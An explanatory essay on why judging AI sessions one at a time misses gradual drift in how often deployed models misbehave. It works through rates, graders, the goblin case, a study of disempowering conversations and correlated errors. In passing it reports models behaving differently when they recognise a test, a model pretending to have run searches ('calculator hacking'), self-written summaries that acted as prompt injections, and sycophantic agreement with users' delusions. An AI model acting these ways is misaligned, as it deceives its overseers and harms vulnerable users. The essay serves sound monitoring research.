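# Why individual sessions can look fine while a deployed AI model drifts towards a serious incident

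## Judging a session and judging a deployment

People use AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for advice, company, schoolwork, programming and much else, in many millions of conversations and tasks a day. The companies that build these models check them before and after release, and much of this checking involves judging whether the model behaved acceptably in a single conversation or task. This is a sensible way to find out whether a particular conversation went well, but a poor way to find out how often conversations go badly, for which people, and whether the number is growing. A model in public use can therefore become more dangerous over weeks or months while almost every inspected conversation looks fine. The problem may be discovered only when there is a serious incident, meaning an event in which the system causes or contributes to grave harm, such as a user's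 death.

### Sessions, deployments, harnesses and graders

A *session* is one continuous exchange between a user and a model. It can be a single question and answer, or a long task where the model works as an agent, running programs and editing files for hours. A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply. A *transcript* is the full record of a session, including any reasoning and tool use.

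A *deployment* is a model in real use, together with its users, tools, settings and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed ahead of every session). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. By that definition, a trial with a small share of users is a deployment.

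The *harness* is the software between the model and the user that supplies the model with instructions, tools, memory and settings. A model alone only produces text. When it appears to open a web page, it writes a request, and the harness fetches the page and returns the contents. Anthropic describes its harness as the loop that calls Claude and routes Claude's tool requests to the systems that handle them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and model together. An edit to the harness can therefore change how a deployment behaves even if nobody has retrained the model.

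A *grader* is an AI model or classifier that labels sessions for a given behaviour, for instance "the model lied about using a tool". (Anthropic also uses the word for simple code checks and human raters.) A grader's label is narrower than a finding of harm. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on psychological safety, proposes graders that mark specific risky behaviours reply by reply. It warns against treating any single mark as evidence that a user was harmed, and relies instead on how the marks accumulate across conversations and over time.

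### How developers check a model

Most checking starts before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that was too flattering and agreeable, lists the checks used at the time. OpenAI ran test prompts in mathematics, coding and chat. Staff who knew the intended behaviour well spent time talking to the new model. Safety tests covered malicious requests and high-stakes questions about suicide or health. Finally, the company gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared totals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the old model.

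Developers can also monitor a model in use, and Anthropic describes the weaknesses of each way of doing so. Monitoring live traffic picks up problems that artificial tests miss, but only after they have reached users. Few users send feedback, and those who do tend to report severe faults and seldom explain them. Reading transcripts catches subtle faults, and Anthropic advises teams to read a sample every week, but this is slow and does not scale. Graders can handle larger volumes, but their results vary on the same material, and developers have to calibrate them against human judgement.

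A score on a pre-release test is usually a percentage of prompts that someone chose because they were hard, so it does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that error rates on its difficult mental-health tests do not represent average traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues add that test sets may be too narrow to cover what users do, and that models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classed at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

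Their alternative was to take the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations, have an unreleased model write the next reply, and use graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This gives the developer a forecast to compare with live traffic after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real figure. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, and the real figure was 35.2.

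### Behaviour as a set of probabilities

A model may give two different answers to the same question. At each point in a reply, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software normally draws one of them at random. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Someone who watched one success could not tell this agent from one that always succeeds.

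*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that an output sampled in reply to it shows a given behaviour. This probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even though any one output either shows the behaviour or doesn't. The researchers sampled many outputs from the same query and found requests for dangerous instructions that the model nearly always refused but occasionally answered.

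Suppose a deployment handles n sessions, and session i has probability pᵢ of showing the behaviour. The *rate* is the share of sessions in which the behaviour occurs, and its expected value is the average of those probabilities:

r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A single session is one sample from a deployment. The deployment's failure rate is measured across all its sessions, and it depends on who uses the model and what they ask as well as on the model.

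Jones and colleagues also write down the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once somewhere, which they call the aggregate risk:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every pᵢ is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing a case, while ten million queries in real use have a chance above 99.99%. The difference comes entirely from the number of queries. In practice, test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Extrapolation can bridge part of this gap. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. But their method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, so it doesn't account for changes in real queries after the test.

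A rate also needs a stated unit. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same traffic therefore gives a rate of 70 per 100,000 users or 10 per 100,000 messages.

### The argument

With these notions in place, the case for watching rates as well as sessions can be put in five steps:

1. The safety of a deployment depends partly on how often harmful behaviours occur in it, and in whose sessions.
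2. One acceptable session is almost no evidence about how often a behaviour occurs.
3. Much of the checking that developers do judges sessions one at a time.
4. The frequency of a behaviour can change slowly.
5. Therefore a deployment can become unsafe while reviewers rightly pass nearly every session they read.

Whether a behaviour is acceptable depends only partly on how often it occurs. Some behaviours, such as giving working instructions for a chemical weapon, are so grave that one transcript is enough to condemn the deployment. For most behaviours, frequency matters more, and so does who the user is. A reply that plays along with a story about stolen thoughts is harmless to a novelist but may be dangerous to someone in a psychotic episode. Such people are numerous even though they are a tiny share of users. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About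 How People Use ChatGPT* puts weekly users at over 700 million in July 2025, and 0.07% of 700 million is 490,000 people.

One good session is nearly worthless as evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour occurs in 2 sessions per 100,000, a randomly chosen session has a 99.998% chance of being free of it. If it occurs in 20 per 100,000, the chance is 99.98%. A clean session therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.00018. After a thousand clean sessions in a row, the factor is still only about 1.2.

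The claim about how developers check their models is the most open to dispute. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, argue that evaluation concentrates on individual prompts and responses and so overlooks what builds up over repeated use, but their paper is conceptual and contains no measurements. Williams and colleagues carry more weight because they write from inside a leading developer, and they too find that most pre-release evaluations give limited evidence about how often misbehaviour will occur. But their own study measures rates directly, and A/B tests compare totals by design, so it would be wrong to say that developers look only at single sessions. The argument still holds if much of the checking looks at single sessions and the rest may not count the behaviour that is changing.

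Under the formula for the rate, slow change can come from the model or from its users. If 99% of sessions are about programming and show a behaviour at 1 per 100,000, while the other 1% are about personal troubles and show it at 101 per 100,000, the overall rate is 2 per 100,000. If the share of personal sessions grows to 19%, the overall rate rises to 20, even though the model treats each kind of request as it did before. Real use also shifts, though less dramatically. OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Measured rates also change while a model is in service. For the typical behaviour tracked by Williams and colleagues, the rate varied more within one deployment than between one model and its successor. However, OpenAI changed system prompts along the way, which makes that comparison harder to interpret,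 and the behaviours with the largest swings varied more between models. *Drift*, a gradual change over time in the rate of a behaviour in a deployment, is therefore a real possibility, though some of the movement in these figures may have come in jumps.

A deployment can drift towards a serious incident even when reviewers are right to pass the individual sessions. It doesn't follow that most serious incidents happen this way.

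### A worked example

Suppose a deployment handles 10 million sessions a day, or 70 million a week. That is modest by current standards. ChatGPT users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, which would make 50 million sessions a day even at fifty messages each. The audience has grown since, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

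In this deployment the model sometimes does something plainly bad, such as urging a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. This happens in 2 of every 100,000 sessions at week 0. The rate grows by about 12% a week, reaching 20 per 100,000 at week 20. Each week a staff member reads 500 randomly chosen transcripts and judges every one correctly.

| Week | Rate per 100,000 sessions | Cases that week | Sessions free of the behaviour | Chance that the reader meets a case that week |
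|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1,400 | 99.998% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2,490 | 99.996% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 4,430 | 99.994% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 11.2 | 7,870 | 99.989% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 20.0 | 14,000 | 99.980% | 9.5% |

Over the 21 weeks from week 0 to week 20, the behaviour occurs about 117,000 times. If the rate had stayed at its *baseline*, the earlier level used for comparison, there would have been 29,400 cases, so the rise accounts for nearly 88,000. Three quarters of all cases fall in the last ten weeks. Meanwhile, the share of sessions with nothing wrong in them has fallen by less than 0.02 percentage points.

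The reader gets through 10,500 transcripts in that time and can expect to see the behaviour 0.84 times on average. The chance of never seeing it is 43%. Finding no cases would offer little reassurance, because the chance of that would have been 81% with no rise, which is less than twice as high. The chance of seeing exactly one case is 36%. The reader could not tell from that one transcript whether the behaviour had become ten times as common since the spring or had stayed at the same rate.

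## What drift is and how it arises

A complete count across all 70 million weekly sessions would have shown the rise that the reader in this example could not see, but not its cause. A count can rise because the model has changed, because different people are using it, or because someone has changed how they count, and the right response differs in each case.

Some researchers use "drift" for any difference between two versions of a model, and others use it for a change during one long conversation. Here it has a narrower meaning, a gradual change in a deployment's rate.

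### Drift and the changes that resemble it

A *step change* is an abrupt change in a rate, usually caused by one update, such as the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025. In the worked example, one bad update in week 10 could have raised the rate as much as the slow rise did, and someone who measured only in weeks 0 and 20 could not tell the two apart. If nobody acted, the step would produce more cases over the period (about 168,000, against 117,000 for the slow rise), but it would be easier to spot and explain because someone could look up what changed in week 10.

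In practice, sudden changes and gradual drift can be hard to tell apart. Developers often release an update to a growing share of users, so a sudden change in the model produces a gradual change in the deployment's rate. A series of small updates, each raising the rate slightly, also looks like drift to anyone who measures it once a month.

A change in users can produce drift even when the model stays the same. For example, if a behaviour is more common in conversations about personal troubles, it will appear more often as the share of those conversations grows. This counts as drift because a deployment includes its users, and more of them encounter the behaviour. But going back to last month's model would not help. Running a fixed set of prompts again can help show whether the model has changed. If it answers them as it did before, the change in users is the more likely cause.

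A change in the grader affects only the measured rate, so it is not drift. Suppose the real rate stays at 2 per 100,000, and the grader finds every real case but also flags 10 clean sessions per 100,000. The measured rate is then 12. If a revised grader flags 20 clean sessions instead of 10, the measured rate rises to 22 although the deployment has not changed. Running the new grader over old transcripts shows that the grader caused the increase. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a grader's faults cancel out in comparisons over time as long as they stay the same, unless the change being measured falls entirely within the grader's blind spots.

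The remaining explanation is random variation. A model's outputs are partly random, so two measurements of an unchanged deployment will rarely agree exactly. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers goes from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each rate comes from 1,000 answers, that is 4 misaligned answers against 9. The difference is only 1.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so chance could easily produce it. With 10,000 answers per rate, the difference would be 4.4 times its standard error, and chance would be a poor explanation.

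Kaplan's remedy is a *null test*, in which the researcher compares two separate samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and a real change has to be larger than that to be detected. On two small open models, Kaplan's method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. That is precise by the standards of the field, but one percentage point is 1,000 per 100,000, so such a test would miss the entire rise in the worked example.

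### Change within one long session

A model's behavior can also change during a long session. This change happens over turns instead of weeks, and it can occur while the deployment's rate stays flat.

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in 57 real sessions, mostly programming work, that volunteers donated. The longest had 2,484 user turns. At chosen points, the researchers copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then deleted the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the manner of a neutral programming assistant. In one case, the model said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the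 real session.

In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real material than after the filler. Claude had produced that session, so most of the models were continuing another model's conversation. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present a tenth of the way through and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier material with a summary to save space, changed the gap by only 0.03 points on average.

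The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The average gap for the full collection was 0.165 points with the main grader, but when Ding and colleagues tried graders from five model families, the results differed even in direction. The same models shifted most under all five graders, and simple measures that needed no grader, such as counts of hedging phrases, also showed a shift in the 9,643-step session. These findings concern tone, expressed preferences and some failures to follow formatting instructions, none of which is grave harm.

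Other behaviours do change as a conversation goes on. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT in which another AI model played a trusting user, often one with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. The older model, GPT-4o, suggested outside help most often around turn 4 and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation continued.

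Changes of this kind can contribute to drift if people's habits shift. If GPT-4o's users had gradually moved from short chats to long ones, a growing share of its replies would have come late in conversations, where it seldom suggested help. Its overall rate of suggesting help would have fallen, even though the model behaved at turn 15 as it always had.

### How a deployment can drift with fixed weights

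A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay the same until somebody trains or replaces the model. But how likely the model is to show a behaviour in a session also depends on everything it reads in that session, including the system prompt, tool results, stored notes from earlier sessions and the user's messages. Any of these can change without a change to the weights.

Kirgis and colleagues compared the ChatGPT website with the API, the interface through which developers send text to a model from their own software. OpenAI's documentation presents the model as the same on both. Human graders scored GPT-4o's harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, at 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 on the website, giving stronger instances more weight. GPT-4o also referred users to help about 40 times as often on the website. The system prompt, safety filters,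 tools and some of the training may differ between the two routes, and the researchers could not see inside either, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness. It does mean that results from one route may be a poor guide to the other.

Kaplan's experiments give clearer evidence on this point because the weights were known to be identical. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested it with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. If a few did so each week, each one's product would change abruptly, but the rate of harmful answers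 across all products would rise gradually.

Tools can have a similar effect. A model cannot delete a customer's files until the harness gives it a tool to do so, and each new tool adds ways to go wrong. The web pages a search tool fetches also change from month to month.

The evidence on memory is thin and comes from the summaries that models write of their own long tasks. Pearl (2026), in *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that in 27 cases an unreleased model wrote summaries that worked as *prompt injections*, meaning instructions planted in material that a model will read. This happened during training, not in a deployment, but it does show that a behaviour can pass from one stretch of work to the next through stored text alone.

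### The goblin case

The best-documented example of a habit spreading through a company's models is the use of the word "goblin", which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces over about five months and several model releases.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

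The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and both users and staff noticed it. This time OpenAI broke the figures down by the "personality" that users had chosen, a setting that changes the system prompt. The "Nerdy" option, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of the traffic.

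The Nerdy prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI also trains its models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward also had the unintended effect of favouring outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins over outputs for the same task that did not.

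The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common in those outputs, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the prompt. OpenAI describes a loop that can spread a tic in this way:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in what the model writes during training.
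4. Developers reuse some of this writing for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Both this and the parallel rise with and without the Nerdy prompt fit the feedback loop. But OpenAI reports no experiment in which it removed only the reused examples, so it is unclear how much of the spread came from them and how much from the reward alone.

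OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model's reasoning version, then used creature words less often. The prompt change had altered the rate in deployment without retraining. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy option with it.

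OpenAI staff noticed the habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent, and added an instruction to suppress it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning such creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Users still noticed the habit. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, the first were people running the model in OpenClaw, a separate harness for autonomous agents, where it kept calling software bugs gremlins.

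Much of this change came in steps, because the rate moved when OpenAI released a new model or withdrew a setting. Over the whole period, though, it looked like drift and caused the same difficulty. As OpenAI points out, one "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and even charming, and no test score dropped sharply to reveal the problem. The first measurement was made because one researcher was curious about two words, and the habit then continued through two more releases.

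The goblin metaphors were harmless, and the case doesn't prove that a dangerous habit would spread as easily. The same loop could reinforce a harmful habit, but developers test for dangerous outputs and filter them from training data much more carefully than they filter metaphors. On the other hand, a habit such as agreeing too readily with a user's suspicions is harder to find than mentions of goblins, because there is no single word to search for.

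### A rise in disempowering conversations

The fullest public evidence on a potentially harmful behaviour comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might weaken a person's judgement. They define three forms of *disempowerment potential*. In reality distortion, the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance because Claude agrees that the neighbours are spying on them. In value judgement distortion, the user lets Claude make moral judgements for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In action distortion, the user lets Claude make personal decisions for them, often by sending messages exactly as Claude wrote them.

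The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out those with no bearing on the question, mainly technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. It also graded conditions that might make harm more likely, including how vulnerable the user seemed. The researchers worked from the grades and from automatic summaries of groups of conversations, to protect users' privacy. Anthropic published the results as "one in so many" conversations, which gives these approximate rates per 100,000:

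| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1,700 | 410 | 76 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1,400 | 480 | 48 |
| Action distortion potential | 2,100 | 880 | 17 |
| User vulnerability | 2,500 | 1,800 | 300 |

At this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The risk also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

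These rates measure a risky pattern, and most such conversations may have done no damage. The grader found signs that the user had accepted or acted on a distortion in fewer conversations, 48 per 100,000 for reality distortion and 18 per 100,000 for action distortion. Some of those users wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret a decision rarely return to the same conversation to say so.

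The figures in the severe column may be unreliable. More than 95% of the grader's labels fell within one level of a human's label, but on a four-level scale the grader could still confuse moderate and severe cases. For action distortion, moderate cases outnumber severe ones by about fifty to one. If the grader rated just 1% of the moderate cases one level too high, those errors would make up about half of the severe cases.

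One week of data cannot show a trend. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. They graded 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 from each full month. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most clearly after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Signs of vulnerability also rose, and by the end about 4% of the rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability.

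New models may have caused the rise, which was sharpest at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But Sharma and colleagues observe that the rise unfolded over several months, whereas a new model alone should have produced a jump at release. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, has been falling from one generation of its models to the next. Sycophantic agreement was the most common route to reality distortion in the study, so if the models caused the rise, they did so while becoming less sycophantic.

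A change in what people talk about could explain part of the increase, but not all of it. The riskiest topics took up a growing share of the rated conversations, and the rate also rose within those topics.

Or the users may have changed. People may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles as they got used to it, or more people in difficulty may have started using it. The researchers think it less likely that users' lives became steadily harder over the year. Some users in the study had also built up habits that carried over between sessions. Those most attached to Claude wrote "memory files" to preserve their relationship with it across conversations. In such cases, the user's stored text keeps a pattern going even if the model's weights don't change.

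The rise may reflect only a change in which conversations users rate, and this explanation would weaken the finding most. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 30 are disempowering and 400 are complaints about plain failures such as broken code. If a better model eliminates 300 of those complaints, the same 30 conversations go from 3% of the total to 4.3%, even though people use Claude the same way. This could also happen within each topic, so the rise within risky topics does not rule it out. The share of ratings that were thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Fewer complaints about failures would produce that increase, but so would users liking the newer models more. Users may also have liked the disempowering conversations, which received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

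A revised grader is easier to rule out as the cause of the trend, because the researchers used the same grader and instructions for every month.

The other explanations all predict a growing share of disempowering conversations among those that users rate, and the historical data contain only this share. Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations. A random sample of all conversations, repeated every month, would remove the effect of who chooses to give ratings. Following the same people over time would show whether individuals were changing or new kinds of users were arriving. Giving the same conversation openings to older and newer models would isolate the model's effect. The December sample could be the start of the monthly series, but the study did not follow users from one conversation to the next. For now, it is reasonable to believe that the rate rose among rated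 conversations, but it is not known whether it rose across Claude's users as a whole.

### Repeated tests from outside

Researchers without access to a company's traffic can still ask a model the same questions on different dates. This rules out changes in users, so any difference in the results must come from the model, its harness, the grader or chance.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two models often changed in opposite directions. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. When the models were asked whether numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

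To measure how much answers vary by chance, researchers gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. From March to June, 27% of the model's opinions changed, far more than chance would explain.

Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputes this, arguing that a change in a model's behavior is different from a loss of capability. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. The essay's tests on 500 composite numbers showed that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always answered "composite". According to the essay, neither version was working out the answer.

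The later version of the paper, with equal numbers of primes and composites, still shows the fall to 51.1%. The disagreement may be due to the choice of composites. The essay's test used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, including many that anyone could recognise as composite from the last digit.

The programming results support the essay's distinction. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the extra text removed, the June code passed the tests 70% of the time, up from 52% in March. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Even if they were getting better,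 the change was a failure for anyone whose software depended on the old format.

Those were two dated versions, so developers could see that they were different. Kirgis and colleagues found a large change in a model whose name stayed the same. In October 2025 they tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" through the API and compared the results with mid-August results from an earlier project, SpiralBench, using the same 14 conversation openings and an AI grader. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, such as disagreeing with a delusion or suggesting help. In October it showed more protective behaviour than harmful behaviour, by a similar factor.

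GPT-4o, which served as a rough control, had about the same results on both dates, so a difference in procedure between the two projects is less likely to have caused the reversal. The exact size of the reversal is less certain, because 14 conversations is a small sample and the factor of ten comes from the AI grader. Human graders who scored the October conversations found about 2.6 times as much protective behaviour as harmful behaviour. Kaplan criticises studies of this kind, including the 2023 one, because none of them reports the smallest change it could have detected.

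This time the change was an improvement, but nobody could have detected it from the model's name. OpenAI describes "gpt-5-chat-latest" as pointing to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using, so the company can replace the model without changing the name. Because the model was measured on only two dates, the reversal could have come from one update or several small ones, and an outsider would need OpenAI's release records to find out which.

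## Harm that no single session contains

To count a behaviour, someone has to decide which sessions show it. That is easy when the model urges a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, because anyone who reads the transcript can see the fault. With other harms, each transcript looks acceptable on its own, so a reviewer who read them one at a time could pass them all.

### Rare failures, frequency harms and build-up harms

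A *rare failure*, such as the medicine advice in the worked example, is plainly bad each time but seldom happens. A *frequency harm* comes from behaviour that is harmless or debatable once but does damage when common across many users' sessions. A *build-up harm* falls on one person over many sessions, none of which would have done much damage alone.

More careful reading helps with rare failures. A reviewer who skims might notice 60% of the bad replies in the transcripts they are given, and one who reads slowly might notice 95%.

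Even a skilled reviewer cannot tell from a single transcript how often a behaviour occurs, and some harms depend on that frequency. If 1% of answers about an election lean slightly towards a candidate in one deployment and 90% do in another, the same leaning answer can appear word for word in both. A reviewer who judges by the transcript alone must give it the same verdict in each case, although only the second deployment is likely to affect the election. Harms that build up over a user's many sessions raise the same difficulty, because the transcript of a mildly flattering reply may not show whether it is the user's first or ninetieth.

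A reviewer can instead label which way each answer leans, if at all, and add up the labels. The totals measure the deployment, even if the reviewer reads no more carefully than before. For build-up harms, the reviewer also has to group the labels by user. Skumanich and Kim give the example of a writing assistant whose texts all suit their tasks, while unrelated teams keep receiving the same narrative structure. They propose watching for such patterns without tracking individuals, which would work for frequency harms but could not show whether 90 flattering sessions belonged to 90 people or to one.

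### Voters, savers and a troubled user

Suppose 10 million people ask the same model about a close election, and an accident of training makes its answers give slightly more space to one candidate's strengths. Every statement is true. A reviewer might want another sentence about the opponent but would have no good reason to fail the answer. If the lean persuades one reader in 200 to switch to the favored candidate, the margin changes by 100,000 votes, because each of the 50,000 switches takes a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other. That may be enough to decide the election, even though no voter was badly misinformed.

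The direction of the lean matters as well as its frequency. If half the answers leaned each way, just as many sessions would be one-sided, but the switches would largely cancel out. A grader that marked answers only as "one-sided" would report the same rate in both cases.

Suppose 2 million people each have $5,000 to invest, and the model recommends the same small fund to all of them. Its fees are slightly high, costing each person $25 a year more than a better choice would. A reviewer would call the tip mediocre but within the range of ordinary advice, yet the extra fees total $50 million a year. The larger danger comes from everyone following the tip. Their $10 billion pushes up the price of whatever the fund holds, so later buyers overpay. If an update then leads the model to recommend selling, many people sell at once and the price drops. A 20% fall would cost each of them $1,000, as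 much as forty years of the extra fees. The tip was worse for each person because so many others received it, and no transcript shows how many did.

Finally, suppose a man who suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him talks to the model every evening for three months. Each time, the model agrees a little more readily than it should, telling him that his suspicion is understandable and that he knows his workplace best. Say he starts 10% sure of the plot, and each session multiplies his odds by 1.05. He is 10.4% sure after one session and 90% sure after 90, although no session moves him by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Real beliefs don't grow this smoothly, and a friend's scepticism might undo a week of agreement.

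This harm can occur without any drift. The model behaves the same way every evening, and the deployment's rate of mild over-agreement can stay flat throughout. Even knowing the exact rate would help little in estimating the harm, because 900,000 sessions with mild over-agreement could mean one each for 900,000 people, which may do almost no damage, or 90 each for 10,000 people, which could do more.

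The example also doesn't fit neatly into one category. By the third month the man may mention that he has resigned and stopped speaking to his sister, and an alert reviewer could then see from one transcript that something was wrong. Graders in Anthropic's disempowerment study detected users' vulnerability from remarks like these. Careful reading can therefore catch some harms that build up across sessions, though it tends to do so late.

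### Why one model's errors add up

Human advisers also give one-sided answers and mediocre tips, but they err in different directions, so many of their errors cancel out across a population. When one model advises everyone, its errors are *correlated*, meaning they tend to go the same way at the same time.

The difference is easy to calculate. Score each adviser's lean on a scale where 0 is balanced, and suppose that leans average 0 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of σ. Let ρ be the correlation between any two advisers. The average lean of N advisers then has a standard deviation of

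σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If advisers' errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 10 points and are independent (ρ = 0), the average lean of 10,000 advisers is typically about 0.1 points. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.2, the average lean is typically about 4.5 points, and adding another million advisers would hardly reduce it. For one model talking to 10,000 people, ρ may be close to 1. Its answers vary from session to session, but around the same centre.

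Correlated errors need not raise the expected number of people who get bad advice. Suppose each of a million people has a 1% chance of getting it. If their advisers err independently, between 9,700 and 10,300 people will almost always be badly advised. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that nobody is badly advised and a 1% chance that all million are. The average is 10,000 in both cases. A reviewer who holds the model to the standard of a reasonable human adviser will be too lenient, because the model can mislead everybody at once.

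The contrast between human advisers and a model has limits. Human advisers can share biases too, because they read the same newspapers and some earn commission on the same products. A model also adapts to whoever is asking. If it leans towards what each voter already believes, these biases will partly cancel in the vote count, though individual voters may become more extreme. A single correction to a shared fault also reaches everyone.

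### Parfit's harmless torturers

A reviewer who passes each session because its effect is too small to matter relies on an assumption that the philosopher Derek Parfit attacked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit thought it a serious mistake to believe that effects nobody can perceive have no moral importance. His best-known example, which McMahan restates in *Defence Against Parfit’s Torturers* (2021), supports an argument with these steps:

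1. A thousand *traditional torturers* each press a button that gives one victim a thousand simultaneous electric shocks. Each shock alone would be imperceptible, but together they cause eight hours of agony. Each torturer acts very wrongly.
2. A thousand *harmless torturers* each press a button that gives one imperceptible shock to every one of a thousand victims.
3. Each victim again receives a thousand shocks and suffers the same agony.
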